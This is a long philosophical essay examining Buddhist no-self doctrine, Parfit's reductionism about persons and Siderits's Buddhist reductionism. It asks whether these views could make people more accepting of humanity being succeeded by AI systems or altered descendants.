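# Buddhist No-Self and Attitudes to Human Succession: Parfit, Siderits, Hughes and the Evidence from Practice

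## What is the no-self doctrine, and how could it be a precedent for attitudes to human succession?

No-self (*anattā* in Pali, *anātman* in Sanskrit) is the Buddhist teaching that no lasting self exists within or behind the changing body and mind. The Buddha, who taught in northern India around the fifth century BCE, held that ignorance of this is a cause of suffering. In the 1970s and 1980s the British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view of persons and concluded that a person's own survival matters less than most people assume. Some people now expect AI systems or altered descendants to replace present-day humanity. If giving up the belief in a self helps people accept their own deaths, it might also help them accept humanity's replacement. Buddhists have lived with the doctrine long enough for their history to count as evidence.

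### The five aggregates

Accounts of the no-self doctrine usually start with the *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta*, which Mendis translates as the Discourse on the Not-self Characteristic. In this short sermon, given to five monks in a deer park near Benares, the Buddha divides a human being into five aggregates: form (the body), feeling (the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral tone of an experience), perception (recognising a thing as this or that), mental formations (such as intentions and habits) and consciousness. He takes each in turn and argues that it is not a self.

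The Buddha argued that if the body were the self, a person could decide how it should be, and it would not cause suffering. People do not have this control over their bodies, feelings or thoughts. The argument seems too demanding, because it assumes that a self would have complete control over itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, the philosopher Mark Siderits suggests a way to defend it, using the principle, held by some Indian philosophers, that nothing can operate on itself, as a knife cannot cut itself. If the self is whatever does the controlling, it can never be the thing it is trying to change. People can want to change any of the five aggregates, so none of them can be the self.

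The other argument is from impermanence. A self would have to last at least from one life to the next. The body lasts only one lifetime and mental events are much shorter, so none of the five aggregates is a self. The conclusion that there is no self also requires the premise that a person is nothing more than the five aggregates, which the Buddha does not state. Some scholars therefore think he left room for a self beyond all experience. Classical Indian philosophers, both Buddhist and non-Buddhist, took him to deny the self outright. Their reading is the relevant one here because the question is how the belief affects people.

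At the end of the sermon the Buddha says that a disciple who sees all this wearies of the aggregates, loses passion for them and becomes free. The five monks do so as they listen. The doctrine therefore includes from the start the idea that no-self changes what people care about. The sermon does not mention the survival of a community or a species.

### The chariot

*The Questions of King Milinda* (Mendis, 1993) abridges a Pali dialogue that contains the best-known illustration of no-self. The dialogue dates from about the beginning of the Christian era and is between a Buddhist monk, Nāgasena, and a Greek king in north-west India. The king is almost certainly the historical Menander, who reigned in the second century BCE. Nāgasena is probably invented.

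The king asks the monk's name. Nāgasena gives it and adds that it is a mere label, because "there is no person as such that is found." The king objects that in that case nobody wears the robes, nobody meditates, and a man who killed Nāgasena would commit no murder. He then asks whether Nāgasena is the hair, the nails or any other part of the body, any of the five aggregates, all five together, or something apart from them. The monk says no each time. The king concludes that there is no Nāgasena and that the monk has lied.

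Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there, and the king says he came by chariot. Nāgasena then asks whether the pole is the chariot, or the axle, or the wheels. The king has to give the same denials, and he ends by explaining that people use the word "chariot" because of the parts. Nāgasena replies that people likewise use the name "Nāgasena" because of a body and the aggregates, and that in the ultimate sense no person is there.

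The king's denial that all the parts together are the chariot is easier to understand in the Chinese version, where Nāgasena asks about the wooden parts assembled and "placed to one side", which sounds more like a heap that nobody could ride in. Anālayo (2021), in *The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha*, finds a more important difference between the two versions. In the Chinese, which appears to be older than the Pali, Nāgasena never says that there is no person. Anālayo thinks that line was added later to the Pali, partly because it makes the king's argument inconsistent. The king first argues that denying persons is absurd, then goes through Nāgasena's parts himself and concludes that there is no Nāgasena. Without the line, the chariot illustrates only that a person is composite. Anālayo gives the same reading of the much older verse, by a nun named Vajirā, from which Nāgasena borrows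 the image.

So "no-self" can mean the modest belief that a person is a changing compound with no core, or the much more drastic belief that, strictly speaking, there are no persons.

### Conventional and ultimate truth

Buddhist philosophers later handled this tension by distinguishing two kinds of truth. A statement is conventionally true if it holds given useful ways of speaking, and ultimately true if it holds independently of them. "The king came by chariot" is only conventionally true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory of Two Truths in India* (2011), the Buddha may never have drawn the distinction explicitly, and recent scholars trace it to the Abhidhamma, the scholastic literature that systematised his teaching.

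The fourth-century philosopher Vasubandhu gave a test for telling the two kinds of object apart: whether the idea of a thing survives when we break it up, physically or in thought. If we smash a pot, nothing remains to call a pot, and if we mentally remove the colour and shape of water, the idea of water goes too. Pots and water are therefore only conventionally real, and so are persons. According to the school whose views Vasubandhu was expounding, atoms and momentary flashes of consciousness, among other things, pass the test. Other Buddhist schools divided the two kinds differently.

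A conventional truth can still be worth keeping. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Siderits gives the example of smoking. People who regard a future body as their own are less likely to accept much pain later for a small pleasure now. On his account, the harm begins when people take the fiction too seriously and forget that it is only a useful one. Its usefulness gives Buddhists a reason to keep much of ordinary prudence, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive indifference to the future from no-self.

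### The lamp that burns all night

Buddhists have also traditionally believed in rebirth, which raises the question of what is reborn if there is no self. King Milinda asks Nāgasena whether the one who is reborn is the same or another. Nāgasena answers, "Neither the same nor another," and begins his explanation with an example from a single life. He asks whether the king is the same as the baby he once was, and the king says that he is another. Nāgasena replies that the king would then have no mother and no teacher, and that a man whose hands were cut off for a crime would not be the one who committed it.

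Nāgasena then gives the example of a lamp that burns all night. The flame is different in the first, middle and last watches, but one lamp gives light throughout, and each flame depends on what came before. His other example is milk that turns to curds, then butter, then ghee. Nobody would call the ghee milk, but it came from the milk. In the Chinese version, the *Nāgasena Bhikṣu Sūtra*, he explicitly applies the lamp example to the passage from one life to the next.

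Kelly translates companion passages in *Questions on Distinguishing Characteristics*. When a man lights one lamp from another, nothing crosses from the first to the second. When a boy learns a verse from his teacher, the verse does not leave the teacher. Nāgasena says rebirth works the same way, with one life causing the next though nothing passes between them. The king worries that wrongdoers would then escape the results of their deeds. Nāgasena answers with the example of a man who steals mangoes. The fruit he took is not the fruit the owner planted, but it grew from it, so the thief still deserves punishment.

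Nāgasena uses no-self here to preserve responsibility and concern across time, basing them on a causal series rather than the self that people had thought necessary. The lamp example does not justify indifference to what comes later in the series.

### Reductionism about persons and Relation R

Parfit's view, reductionism about persons, starts from a similar thought. It holds that a person's existence consists only in a body and a series of physical and mental events, with no further fact such as a soul or Descartes's thinking substance. Donegan (2020), in *Was The Buddha a Reductionist About The Self?*, recounts Parfit's comparison of a person with a nation, which is nothing over and above people living in a certain way on a certain territory. Nations still exist, and Parfit did not deny that people do. Scholars dispute whether Buddhists are reductionists in this sense or eliminativists,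 who hold that there are no persons at all. Hanner (2018), in *Buddhism as Reductionism*, records that Parfit himself changed his mind about which they are.

If no further fact makes someone the same person over time, it is unclear what people want when they want to survive. Parfit's answer was Relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Parfit (1973) had already defined connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as the link between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Continuity consists of a chain of such links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of some day when she was eight, so no memory connects her directly to that day. But if on every day since then she could remember the day before, she still has continuity of memory with it.

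In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit (1995) describes a traveller who enters a machine on Earth. It records the exact state of all his cells, destroys his body and sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy. The man who wakes there seems to remember the traveller's whole life. Some people think this is simply a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller has died and a replica has woken up. Parfit argued that it matters little which view is right, since Relation R is what matters in survival and the man on Mars may have it to the traveller.

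The replica stands in Parfit's Relation R to the original person only if a scanner and a radio signal are the right kind of cause. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, formulates the relation with "any cause", so the replica qualifies. An artificial successor that engineers built from the records of one human life might have that person's memories and character. Whether it also stood in Relation R to that person would depend on which kinds of cause the relation allows.

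### Kinds of succession and extinction

Human succession here means a future in which other beings, such as enhanced descendants or AI systems, take the place of present-day humanity. This could happen by transformation, in which humans change into the successors, perhaps over many generations, much as milk becomes curds in Nāgasena's example. It could also happen by replacement, in which humanity ends and the successors take over, as if the milk were poured away and the jug filled with something else.

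Real cases may be harder to classify. AI systems that learned from human writing got a great deal from humans, much as the boy in Nāgasena's example got his verse from his teacher, but no human turned into an AI system. In the example, the teacher is also still there after the boy has learned the verse.

Replacement means that *Homo sapiens* goes extinct and somebody or something succeeds it. Extinction without successors could follow a pandemic, for instance. A person who values science, music or happiness wherever they occur may reasonably think that the right successors would preserve most of what matters, while a person who loves human beings in particular would lose them either way. The disagreement is partly verbal, because some writers use "humanity" for any descendants of comparable moral standing, even non-biological ones, and on that usage a replacement could happen without human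 extinction. A violent extinction of *Homo sapiens* would bring the same pain and early death to the people living through it, whether or not successors followed.

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Indifference to whether humanity lasts would support only the weaker claim, that replacement is acceptable, because it gives no reason to prefer a world of AI successors to an empty one.

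### The supposed precedent

For the Buddhist case to serve as a precedent for accepting succession, an argument of four steps would have to hold:

1. People come to believe that there is no self.
2. The belief gives them a reason to care less about their own survival.
3. They do in fact care less.
4. The change extends to the survival of humanity, and so to AI successors.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are partly philosophical. Step 3 is a factual claim, which researchers can check by studying people who hold the belief.

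Step 1 depends on what counts as believing the doctrine. People can believe the modest or the drastic version, and they can believe it more or less deeply. Buddhists describe the sense of "I" as an entrenched habit that takes long training to undo, so a person may accept every premise of the Buddha's arguments and still feel as much like a self as before.

Step 2 concerns reasons, and the Buddhist material on it is mixed. The smoking and mango examples support continued concern for the future. The ideal of the arahant, a person who has reached final liberation, counts against it. Milinda asks, in effect, why such people do not hasten their deaths, and Nāgasena quotes the Buddha's disciple Sāriputta: "I delight not in dying, I delight not in living." Sāriputta waits for his time as a hired man waits for his wages. He does, in a way, care less about survival, but he has no leaning towards death,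 and the verse describes someone at the very end of the path.

Step 3 could fail even if step 2 is sound, since people often have reasons that do not move them. Step 3 could also be true for some reason other than no-self. A Buddhist who is calm about death may be calm because she expects another life, in which case no-self contributes little to her calm, and we can learn nothing from it about a species that expects no rebirth.

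Step 4 is the question of whether a reason that applies to a person also applies to a species, and whether Buddhists have in fact extended it that far. The extension doesn't follow automatically, because few people think that humanity has a soul over and above its members, yet many want humanity to survive.

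## What did Parfit find in Buddhism?

Parfit reached his view of persons without Buddhism, and brought it in as support only after he had made his own case. He had studied only modern history as an undergraduate when he read a book by the philosopher David Wiggins, which discusses epileptic patients whose surgeons had disconnected the two halves of their brains. Each patient seemed to have two streams of thought, each unaware of the other. Wiggins then imagined surgeons transplanting the halves of one brain into two empty skulls, so that two people woke up with the same past. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit*, Parfit (1995) credits this imagined case with drawing him into philosophy.

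### Teletransportation and the Combined Spectrum

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, begins with a traveller whom a machine destroys on Earth and copies on Mars. In a second version, a newer machine copies the traveller without destroying him, but it damages his heart and leaves him a few days to live. He can talk to his replica on a screen, and the replica promises to care for the traveller's children and finish his book.

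Parfit agrees with most people that the replica is somebody else. But while they would say that the man on Earth is simply going to die, Parfit thinks the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. This sounds absurd to anyone who believes that a future person must be either the same man or someone else, and that everything depends on which. Parfit attacks this belief with a case he calls the Combined Spectrum.

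Parfit imagines a range of possible operations on himself. In the first, the surgeons do nothing. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at thirty, and the person who wakes up has a few apparent memories of her life and enjoys acting. In each later operation, they replace more of his cells. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

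Parfit wakes up at the near end of the row, and someone else wakes up at the far end. Anyone who thinks there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether he survives must hold that somewhere in the row one operation spares him and the next, which replaces a few more cells, kills him. Nobody could find this boundary by experiment. At some point the patient would wake up believing she was not Parfit, but in this case her belief would prove nothing. Parfit finds it more plausible that in the middle of the row the question "Am I about to die?" has no answer. A patient who knew which cells and memories would change would know everything that was going to happen.

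A believer in souls can resist this argument. If a soul carried a person's mental life, there would be some operation at which all the old memories and traits vanished at once, and surgeons could in principle discover it. Parfit concedes that this might have been true, but he thinks the evidence is against it, because mental life seems to depend on the brain and can continue in part, to any degree. Someone else might stipulate a boundary, say where half the cells are replaced. Parfit answers that an arbitrary boundary gives nobody a reason to dread one operation and welcome another that is almost the same.

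The philosopher W. V. Quine had objected to arguing this way because words like "same person" developed to serve ordinary needs and don't determine an answer in fantastic cases. Parfit replied that people react to these cases with strong beliefs about themselves, and that he wanted to reveal those beliefs, not to study words. Quine's objection also helps Parfit more than it hurts him. If our concepts don't determine an answer in the middle of the row, then the question has no answer there, which is what Parfit was trying to show.

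### Division

The Combined Spectrum shows at most that identity can be indeterminate. Parfit went back to Wiggins's divided-brain case to argue that identity is not what matters.

Parfit supposes that he is one of identical triplets. An accident has fatally injured his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother. He assumes that either half could support his whole mental life. He also assumes that the surgeons could divide the lower brain, though he expects this will never be possible. People have survived strokes that disabled one hemisphere. If only one transplant succeeded, it seems clear that he would survive.

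When both transplants succeed, the original person could be one of the two people who wake up, the other, both or neither. The halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one recipient and not the other. He can hardly be both, since the two might live at opposite ends of the Earth and one day play tennis without recognising each other. Parfit concludes that the original person is neither, and in that sense dies. Yet Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?", since the person's relation to each recipient contains everything it would have contained if the other transplant had failed.

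In a variation of the case, one half of Parfit's brain is already in his brother Jack's body when somebody in another wing of the hospital drops the other half on a concrete floor. On the usual way of counting persons, Parfit wakes up in Jack's body. If the other half had also been transplanted successfully, neither of the people who woke up would have been Parfit. It is hard to believe that his survival could depend on what happens in another wing.

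Parfit states the underlying thought as a formula:

PI = R + U

PI is personal identity, R is Relation R, and U is the fact that R holds uniquely, between one present person and only one future person. In ordinary life U always holds, so identity and R occur together and nobody has to ask which of them gives survival its value. In division, R holds twice and U fails. If identity were what matters, losing U would have to destroy nearly all of R's value. Parfit thinks it cannot, because a second recipient changes nothing in the patient's relation to the first. He gives U a little weight, since the two recipients would both want to write the same book and would both love the same woman. But a man who wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher could now have both careers.

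The weakest point is probably the claim that the person who divides is neither recipient. The philosopher David Lewis held that two people had shared the one body all along and that both survive. On this view identity and Relation R always coincide, so we cannot use division to show which of them matters. Parfit thought this distorted the concept of a person too much, but a reader who cares more about identity than about that concept may not mind.

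In the interview, Parfit defends applying the lesson of such a strange case to ordinary life by comparing the case to a laboratory experiment, in which scientists separate two factors that normally go together to find out which one has the effect. By then he had a second argument that did not rely on science fiction. Suppose his brother is irreversibly unconscious and a machine keeps his heart beating. Someone who knows all this can still ask whether the brother is alive, but that question is only about how to use the word. If the heartbeat does not matter in itself, it cannot matter that the word "alive" applies. Parfit thought the same held for identity, even in everyday cases. Once we know the facts about bodies and mental lives, saying that someone will be the same person only redescribes those facts.

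### "Buddha would have agreed"

Near the end of these arguments in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks whether his claims apply to all people at all times. He believes they do, and would be disturbed to learn that they were merely one line of thought in modern Europe and America. He answers briefly that either we are separately existing entities, distinct from our bodies and experiences, or reductionism is true. He thinks reductionism is true, adds that "Buddha would have agreed", and refers the reader to Appendix J for the evidence.

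Appendix J is little more than a page long and consists of eight short passages, without commentary, that Parfit took from the scholars Steven Collins and Theodore Stcherbatsky. In the first, Nāgasena tells King Milinda that "Nāgasena" is only a name. The next passages are the nun Vajirā's chariot verse, addressed to the tempter Māra, and a saying Parfit attributes to the Buddha, that actions and their consequences exist but the person who acts does not.

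Three of the passages come from Vasubandhu. To explain the Buddha's remark that he was once a teacher named Sunetra, Vasubandhu compares a series of lives to a spreading fire, which we call the same fire although its flames are new at every moment. He also says that a combination of elements has only nominal existence. In another passage, an opponent asks who does the remembering if there is no soul. Vasubandhu answers that a suitable state of mind causes a recollection, and that "Caitra remembers" means only that a recollection has appeared in the stream of events we call Caitra. Parfit adds Stcherbatsky's note that *santāna*, a Buddhist term for an individual, means "stream". He closes with lines from the *Visuddhimagga*, a manual of doctrine and meditation from about the fifth century CE, that compare a human being to a doll: "Just suffering piled up like grass and sticks."

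The exchange about memory is very close to Parfit, who also thought that one could describe the links within a mental life without mentioning anyone who has it. But the appendix offers little evidence about the Buddha himself, because the dialogue with Milinda, the works of Vasubandhu and the *Visuddhimagga* all date from centuries after his death. The words "no person is found here", in the opening quotation, belong to the line that Anālayo thinks someone added to the Pali version later.

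Vasubandhu's opponent was also a Buddhist, one of the Personalists, who held that persons are real and irreducible to their parts. Coseru (2020), in *Reasons and Conscious Persons*, suggests that Parfit's account may fit better with this school than with the texts Parfit drew on. Coseru still thinks Buddhist reductionism supports something close to Parfit's psychological account of identity, but with more attention to the structure of conscious experience and less to causal chains.

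Several of the passages also deny that there are persons. Parfit thought that persons exist, and in the 1995 interview he gave this as his reason for saying, "I do not accept the Buddhist no self view". He then suggested a way to reconcile the two positions. Perhaps people use "person" to mean something whose identity must always be determinate. Anyone who uses the word that way should say that there are no persons, and Parfit would agree that nothing fits the description. He preferred to say that persons exist but their identity is not always determinate. If this is what Buddhists meant, they and Parfit disagree only about how to use the word "person".

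Rebirth is a harder difference. Parfit says in the book that good evidence of reincarnation might have supported belief in a separately existing self, and so counted against his view, but that there is no such evidence. He does not discuss how Buddhists combined rebirth with no-self, as Nāgasena did with his lamps. According to the rest of the saying he quotes about the absent doer, though, no one passes from one set of elements to the next.

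The Buddha's agreement answers the worry that reductionism could only have occurred to a modern European. It would be stronger support for reductionism if Buddhists had good arguments, but Parfit hardly looked into whether they did. Apart from the exchange about memory, he quotes only their conclusions, and the appendix leaves out the Buddha's own arguments about the five aggregates.

### The reply to Nagel

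Parfit also cites the Buddha on whether people can believe reductionism, which bears directly on whether no-self could change anybody's attitudes. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had claimed that people are psychologically incapable of believing reductionism, even if it is true. According to Parfit, the Buddha claimed that believing it is very hard but possible. Parfit agrees with the Buddha. He says that he can believe reductionism himself, so he assumes that others can too.

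Parfit manages to believe his view only "at the reflective or intellectual level", and expects always to have doubts at some other level. He compares himself to someone looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, who knows that he is safe but is still afraid. In the teletransporter he might lose his nerve and pay more for a spaceship. He thinks this fear is irrational. The traveller fears that some deep fact, over and above bodily and mental continuity, will fail to reach Mars, but no such fact would reach Mars by spaceship either. "What I fear will be missing is always missing," he writes. He also accepts the bleak way of putting this, that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and copied.

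Buddhists wanted more than intellectual assent. Parfit says in the interview that monks meditate to internalise the view fully, so that it affects their attitudes and emotions. By that standard, he had internalised it only partly. His reply to Nagel is good evidence that a person can accept the arguments and sincerely call the conclusion true, but much weaker evidence that anyone can stop feeling like a self.

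### The glass tunnel

Even so, Parfit reported a change in how he felt. When he believed in a deep further fact, his life "seemed like a glass tunnel", through which he moved faster every year towards darkness. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared and he was in the open air. Other people seemed closer. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

Parfit also cared less about his death, and he explained this by redescribing it. Instead of saying that nobody living will be him, he says that there will be later experiences, but none will be connected to his present ones by direct links such as memory or the carrying out of an intention. Looser links will remain, since people will remember him and may act on his advice. Described this way, he says, "my death seems to me less bad." He treats future pain similarly, replacing "The person suffering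 will be me" with the statement that there will be suffering related in certain ways to his present experiences.

He could strengthen the effect by vividly imagining himself in the middle of the Combined Spectrum and going over the arguments again. He wrote that this "for a while stuns my natural concern for my future", and he thought being able to do it would be useful before torture or a firing squad. He contrasted himself with David Hume, whose sceptical arguments made him gloomy until he dined and played backgammon with his friends.

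Parfit presents this only as a report of the theory's psychological effects on him, and says that its effects on others may be different. He had spent years defending the theory, and nobody measured his fear of death before and after. The strongest effect was temporary and took effort to produce. He did not claim that everyone ought to react as he did, and he left open whether reductionism removes all reason for special concern about one's own future (the Extreme Claim) or leaves some (the Moderate Claim).

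Parfit's calm about death may also have come from his view of time. Eleven years after the book, he still said that under the new description his death "seems to disappear". In the same answer, he said he was inclined to think the passage of time an illusion. He suggested that a person who cared equally about past and future would not be disturbed by approaching death, because he would have his whole life to look back on. No-self does not require that view of time, so if both comforted Parfit, no-self explains only part of his calm.

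Parfit cared less about his own survival, but he did not become detached in general. A 2026 essay in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle describes an older Parfit who wept in lectures at the thought of the First World War and feared that life was meaningless unless morality was objective. He also cared a great deal about humanity's survival. In the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people, mainly because of all the future history it would prevent.

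### The monks who studied Parfit

Parfit never asked how centuries of belief in no-self had affected Buddhists. He knew what the monks were trying to achieve, and he liked one writer's advice to replace "I am angry" with "Anger has arisen here", but he did not investigate whether such methods worked. The 2026 essay calls his lack of further interest somewhat surprising and notes that he had little occasion to see Buddhism as a lived practice. Yet he held that beliefs about the self can change how people feel, and he could have looked for evidence of this in monasteries.

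The best-known story about Parfit and Buddhism comes from Larissa MacFarquhar's 2011 profile of him in *The New Yorker*, which Tricycle quoted at the time. In her telling, a professor of Oriental religions pointed out to Parfit how close his view was to the Buddhist one, and he was delighted. He later learned that novice monks in Tibet were memorising *Reasons and Persons* and chanting it along with sutras.

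Tricycle then traced the story to Daniel Wikler, a Harvard professor of ethics, who corrected it. The monastery was in northern India, not far from Dharamsala. The magazine's fact-checker had caught the mistake, but through an oversight the correction never reached print. Wikler had arranged for Parfit to inscribe a copy of the book to Tshering Dorje, a scholar from the Lahoul valley with whom Wikler went trekking. A few years later Wikler and Tshering spent a night on the monastery's porch. The next day, as they watched the novices examine one another in the courtyard, Tshering mentioned that he had shared the book with the abbot. The abbot had added some passages from it to the standard material the novices studied, chanted and debated. Wikler told Parfit, who "seemed pleased."

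The story is about one abbot and some passages. Wikler heard it from Tshering, and does not say that he heard anyone chant Parfit or what the novices thought of him. The novices cross-examined each other on whatever they studied, so the abbot may have wanted them to argue with Parfit as much as to learn from him.

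## How does Siderits's Buddhist reductionism differ from Parfit's view?

Parfit quoted Buddhist conclusions but left out most of the arguments. Mark Siderits, a philosopher also trained in Sanskrit, supplied them. In *Buddhist reductionism*, Siderits (1997) argued that the Buddha and the early scholastics held much the same view of persons as Parfit, but as part of a much broader view about everything that has parts. He developed the comparison in *Personal Identity and Buddhist Philosophy* (2003, revised 2015). On his account, Buddhists also had a reason to keep talking about persons, one that preserves much of our ordinary concern for ourselves.

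### Mobs, demons and persons

A reductionist about mobs thinks that mobs exist, but only in the sense that certain people behave in certain ways at one place and time. Siderits asks us to suppose that a mob set fire to government buildings last night. A description of what each person in the street thought, felt and did, including how each affected the others, would be complete without mentioning a mob. A final inventory of what exists therefore need not include mobs. A non-reductionist about some kind of thing thinks the inventory must include it.

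Eliminativists also leave the thing out of the inventory, so Siderits distinguishes them from reductionists by what happens to the old vocabulary. Chemists still speak of covalent bonds, because the term turned out to be a handy way of referring to certain quantum states. Doctors do not treat "possessed by a demon" as a handy way of referring to infection. People believed that demons were malicious, which microbes are not, and that one kind of demon caused diseases we now think unrelated, such as viral and bacterial pneumonia. No rule would translate talk of demons into talk of germs, so doctors had to abandon it. Some words, such as "sunrise", fall in between. People still use it, though they have dropped the theory it came from, in which the sun goes round the Earth.

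An eliminativist about persons treats them like the demons. Siderits finds the clearest statement of this view in the work of the philosopher Jim Stone, who argued in 1988 that prudence, regret, praise and blame make sense only if a person is something over and above a body and a series of events. Stone thought nobody is, so he concluded that these attitudes are irrational and that the concept of a person is incoherent. A reductionist agrees with Stone about what exists, but thinks the attitudes can survive in a reduced form.

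Stone took the Buddha for an eliminativist. Siderits thinks this mistake comes from attending only to what Buddhists say about ultimate truth, and he answers it with an exchange between Nāgasena and a king. When the king said that he was a different person from the baby he had once been, Nāgasena refuted him rather than praising him for grasping the no-self doctrine. On Siderits's reading, "neither the same nor another" is the ultimate truth, because any claim about a person's identity presupposes a person. Conventionally, the king and the baby are the same person, so what the king said is false. He had assumed, as students new to the doctrine still do, that without a lasting self nobody could last from infancy to adulthood. Nāgasena is therefore not an eliminativist, since an eliminativist would want people to stop saying that they were once babies.

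This classification works only if "eliminativism" means a proposal to give up a vocabulary. James Giles, who also calls the Buddha an eliminativist, expected Buddhists to keep the language of personal identity for practical purposes. Siderits accuses him of confusing the terms, but they may hold similar views under different names. Hanner finds the same confusion across this literature, where some scholars call a view reductionism and others call the same view eliminativism. Parfit added to the confusion in 1995 by calling the Buddha's view "eliminative reductionism" and his own "constitutive reductionism". The substantial question, which Stone raises, is whether prudence and responsibility still make sense without a self.

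### Why there are ultimately no chariots

Parfit argued specifically about persons, whereas the philosophers of the Abhidharma, the Buddhist scholastic tradition, argued that nothing with parts is ultimately real, including persons. Siderits reconstructs their argument as follows, using a chariot that we can suppose has twenty real parts.

1. If the chariot is real as well, it is either distinct from its assembled parts or identical with them.
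2. It is not distinct from them. All our evidence for the chariot is evidence for the parts and their arrangement, so a further object would explain nothing.
3. It is not identical with them. The chariot has twenty parts, whereas the parts do not have twenty parts. They are twenty in number. One and the same thing cannot both have a property and lack it.
4. The chariot cannot be real while its parts are unreal. It is itself a part of something larger, the universe, so if only wholes were real there would be only one real thing. It would then be very hard to explain why people find it so useful to draw distinctions within it.
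5. Only things without parts are therefore ultimately real. Minds construct the rest, by treating as one thing many things that regularly occur together.

This conclusion helps with a puzzle that Siderits raises at the start of *Personal Identity and Buddhist Philosophy*. Reductionists often say that a thing "just is" its parts suitably assembled. "Is" suggests that the thing is identical with its parts, but "just" suggests that it is not substantial enough to be identical with anything. On the Buddhist account, the chariot is neither identical with its parts nor something separate from them. People talk of chariots because it is a convenient way to talk about the parts.

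The argument depends mostly on step 2, which shows only that a separate chariot is unnecessary, not that none exists. Step 2 would also fail for any whole that did something its parts could not do. A philosopher who thinks that a whole is its parts, counted as one thing, could reply to step 3 that "has twenty parts" and "are twenty" describe the same fact.

Siderits concedes that some readers find the argument unpersuasive, and he offers a fallback argument similar to Parfit's Combined Spectrum. If we replace an organism's parts bit by bit, there is no exact point when it ceases to exist. Siderits holds that a mind-independent reality could not be vague in this way, so the vagueness must come from our concepts, and organisms must be partly our construction.

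Classical Buddhists never argued this way, and Siderits suggests that their opponents' position gave them no opportunity to. The Nyāya philosophers, who defended the reality of wholes, held that whenever a thing gains or loses a part, or even changes colour, it ceases to exist and a new thing takes its place. This is hard to believe about objects such as chariots, but it leaves very few borderline cases. Siderits knows of no text in which the Nyāya philosophers give that as their reason for holding the view.

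Only *dharmas* survive the argument. These are simple items that pass Vasubandhu's test because they have their nature in their own right, whereas a chariot gets its shape from the shapes of its parts. A particular smell or sensation of pain would count as a *dharma*, but a fit of jealousy would not, because it combines many feelings and thoughts.

This goes well beyond Parfit, who reduced persons partly to brains and bodies. Brains and bodies also have parts, so on the Buddhist argument they are no more ultimately real than the person is. Parfit avoided committing himself to a final list of what is ultimately real. Siderits wonders whether he did this to appeal to as many readers as possible, and readers can indeed accept Parfit's view without denying that brains are ultimately real.

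Siderits does not want people to stop believing in chariots. In a passage from the 2015 edition that Coseru quotes, he says the chariot example should help us see how we could all be mistaken about "I", since in both cases we have "a many masquerading as a one."

### Why Buddhists keep the word "person"

People say "forest" to avoid listing trees, and "person" to avoid describing an enormous series of events. But the convenience of a short word would not justify worrying more about one's own toothache next year than about a stranger's. Siderits justifies this greater concern for one's own future by its results.

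A city consists only in buildings, streets and people arranged in a certain way. Residents who take some pride in their city tend to act in ways that benefit everyone who lives there, so it is reasonable to encourage civic pride, but not chauvinism, because the chauvinist seems to think the city exists over and above its streets and people.

Concern for oneself works in a similar way, as with the smoker who refrains because he regards a future body as his own. Any later pain from smoking would occur in the same causal series as his present thoughts, but no deeper fact would make it his. Pain is bad whoever has it, so everyone has a reason to prevent this pain, but he is usually in the best position to do so. Treating the later stages of one's own series as oneself therefore tends to reduce suffering overall, which is why Siderits's Buddhists keep the practice.

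Siderits therefore favours Parfit's Moderate Claim, that some special concern for one's own future is still reasonable. He thinks people who make the Extreme Claim still half believe in persons. A man who says he has no reason to care about a future sufferer because it will not be him assumes that the man who exists now is him, and that this is why the present matters. But no person ultimately exists even now, and the person who conventionally exists now will still exist next week.

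Parfit treated Relation R itself as what matters in survival, whereas in Siderits's example the causal series mainly determines who is best placed to act. It follows that special concern is sensible when it leads someone to see a dentist, but should fade where it does no good, as with dread of a death that nobody can prevent. Siderits says that "existential dread may be unjustifiable." It also follows that people would have a reason to adopt a different convention about who counts as the same person if it reduced suffering more. Siderits expects the present convention to do better than the available alternatives, but he offers no evidence beyond examples like these.

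He adds in a footnote that Buddhists have a religious use for the convention. People who think of themselves as persons want to escape suffering, which leads them to take up the Buddhist path. The convention therefore helps them come to recognize that the person is a fiction.

In the book, Siderits calls the resulting attitude "ironic engagement". As Hanner describes it, someone with this attitude commits fully to their friendships and projects while knowing that persons do not ultimately exist, and that their attachments are worth having because they increase happiness. Siderits offers it as a reply to the objection that people who try to maximise everyone's welfare become alienated from those they love.

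Fletcher (2023), in *Buddhist No-Self Reductionism, Moral Address, and the Metaphysics of Moral Practice*, argues that if Buddhists are reductionists, they cannot have sincere ethical intentions towards persons, and so cannot belong fully to a moral community in which people address claims to one another. The objection is strong if sincerity requires believing that the other person is ultimately real. But sincerity may not require this, since people can be sincerely loyal to a club that they know is nothing over and above its members.

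Siderits also uses the convention to protect moral responsibility. In his theory of "Buddhist paleocompatibilism," persons are free and responsible at the conventional level, while at the ultimate level there are only events that cause other events. If we do not mix the vocabularies of the two levels, the laws governing events do not conflict with persons' choices. Coseru (2023), in *Reason's Myriad Way*, notes that no Indian Buddhist is known to have held this theory and that Siderits is not sure it is true. The theory therefore shows only what Buddhists could have said about responsibility.

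### The price in metaphysics

Siderits thinks Parfit's practical conclusions require the Buddhist metaphysics, or something like it. Parfit said the facts of personal identity are "less deep" than people suppose. Siderits takes this to mean that statements about identity are conventionally but not ultimately true, which makes sense only if there is such a thing as ultimate truth. He also thinks people will change how they live only if they find that their habits rest on something their own minds have made up.

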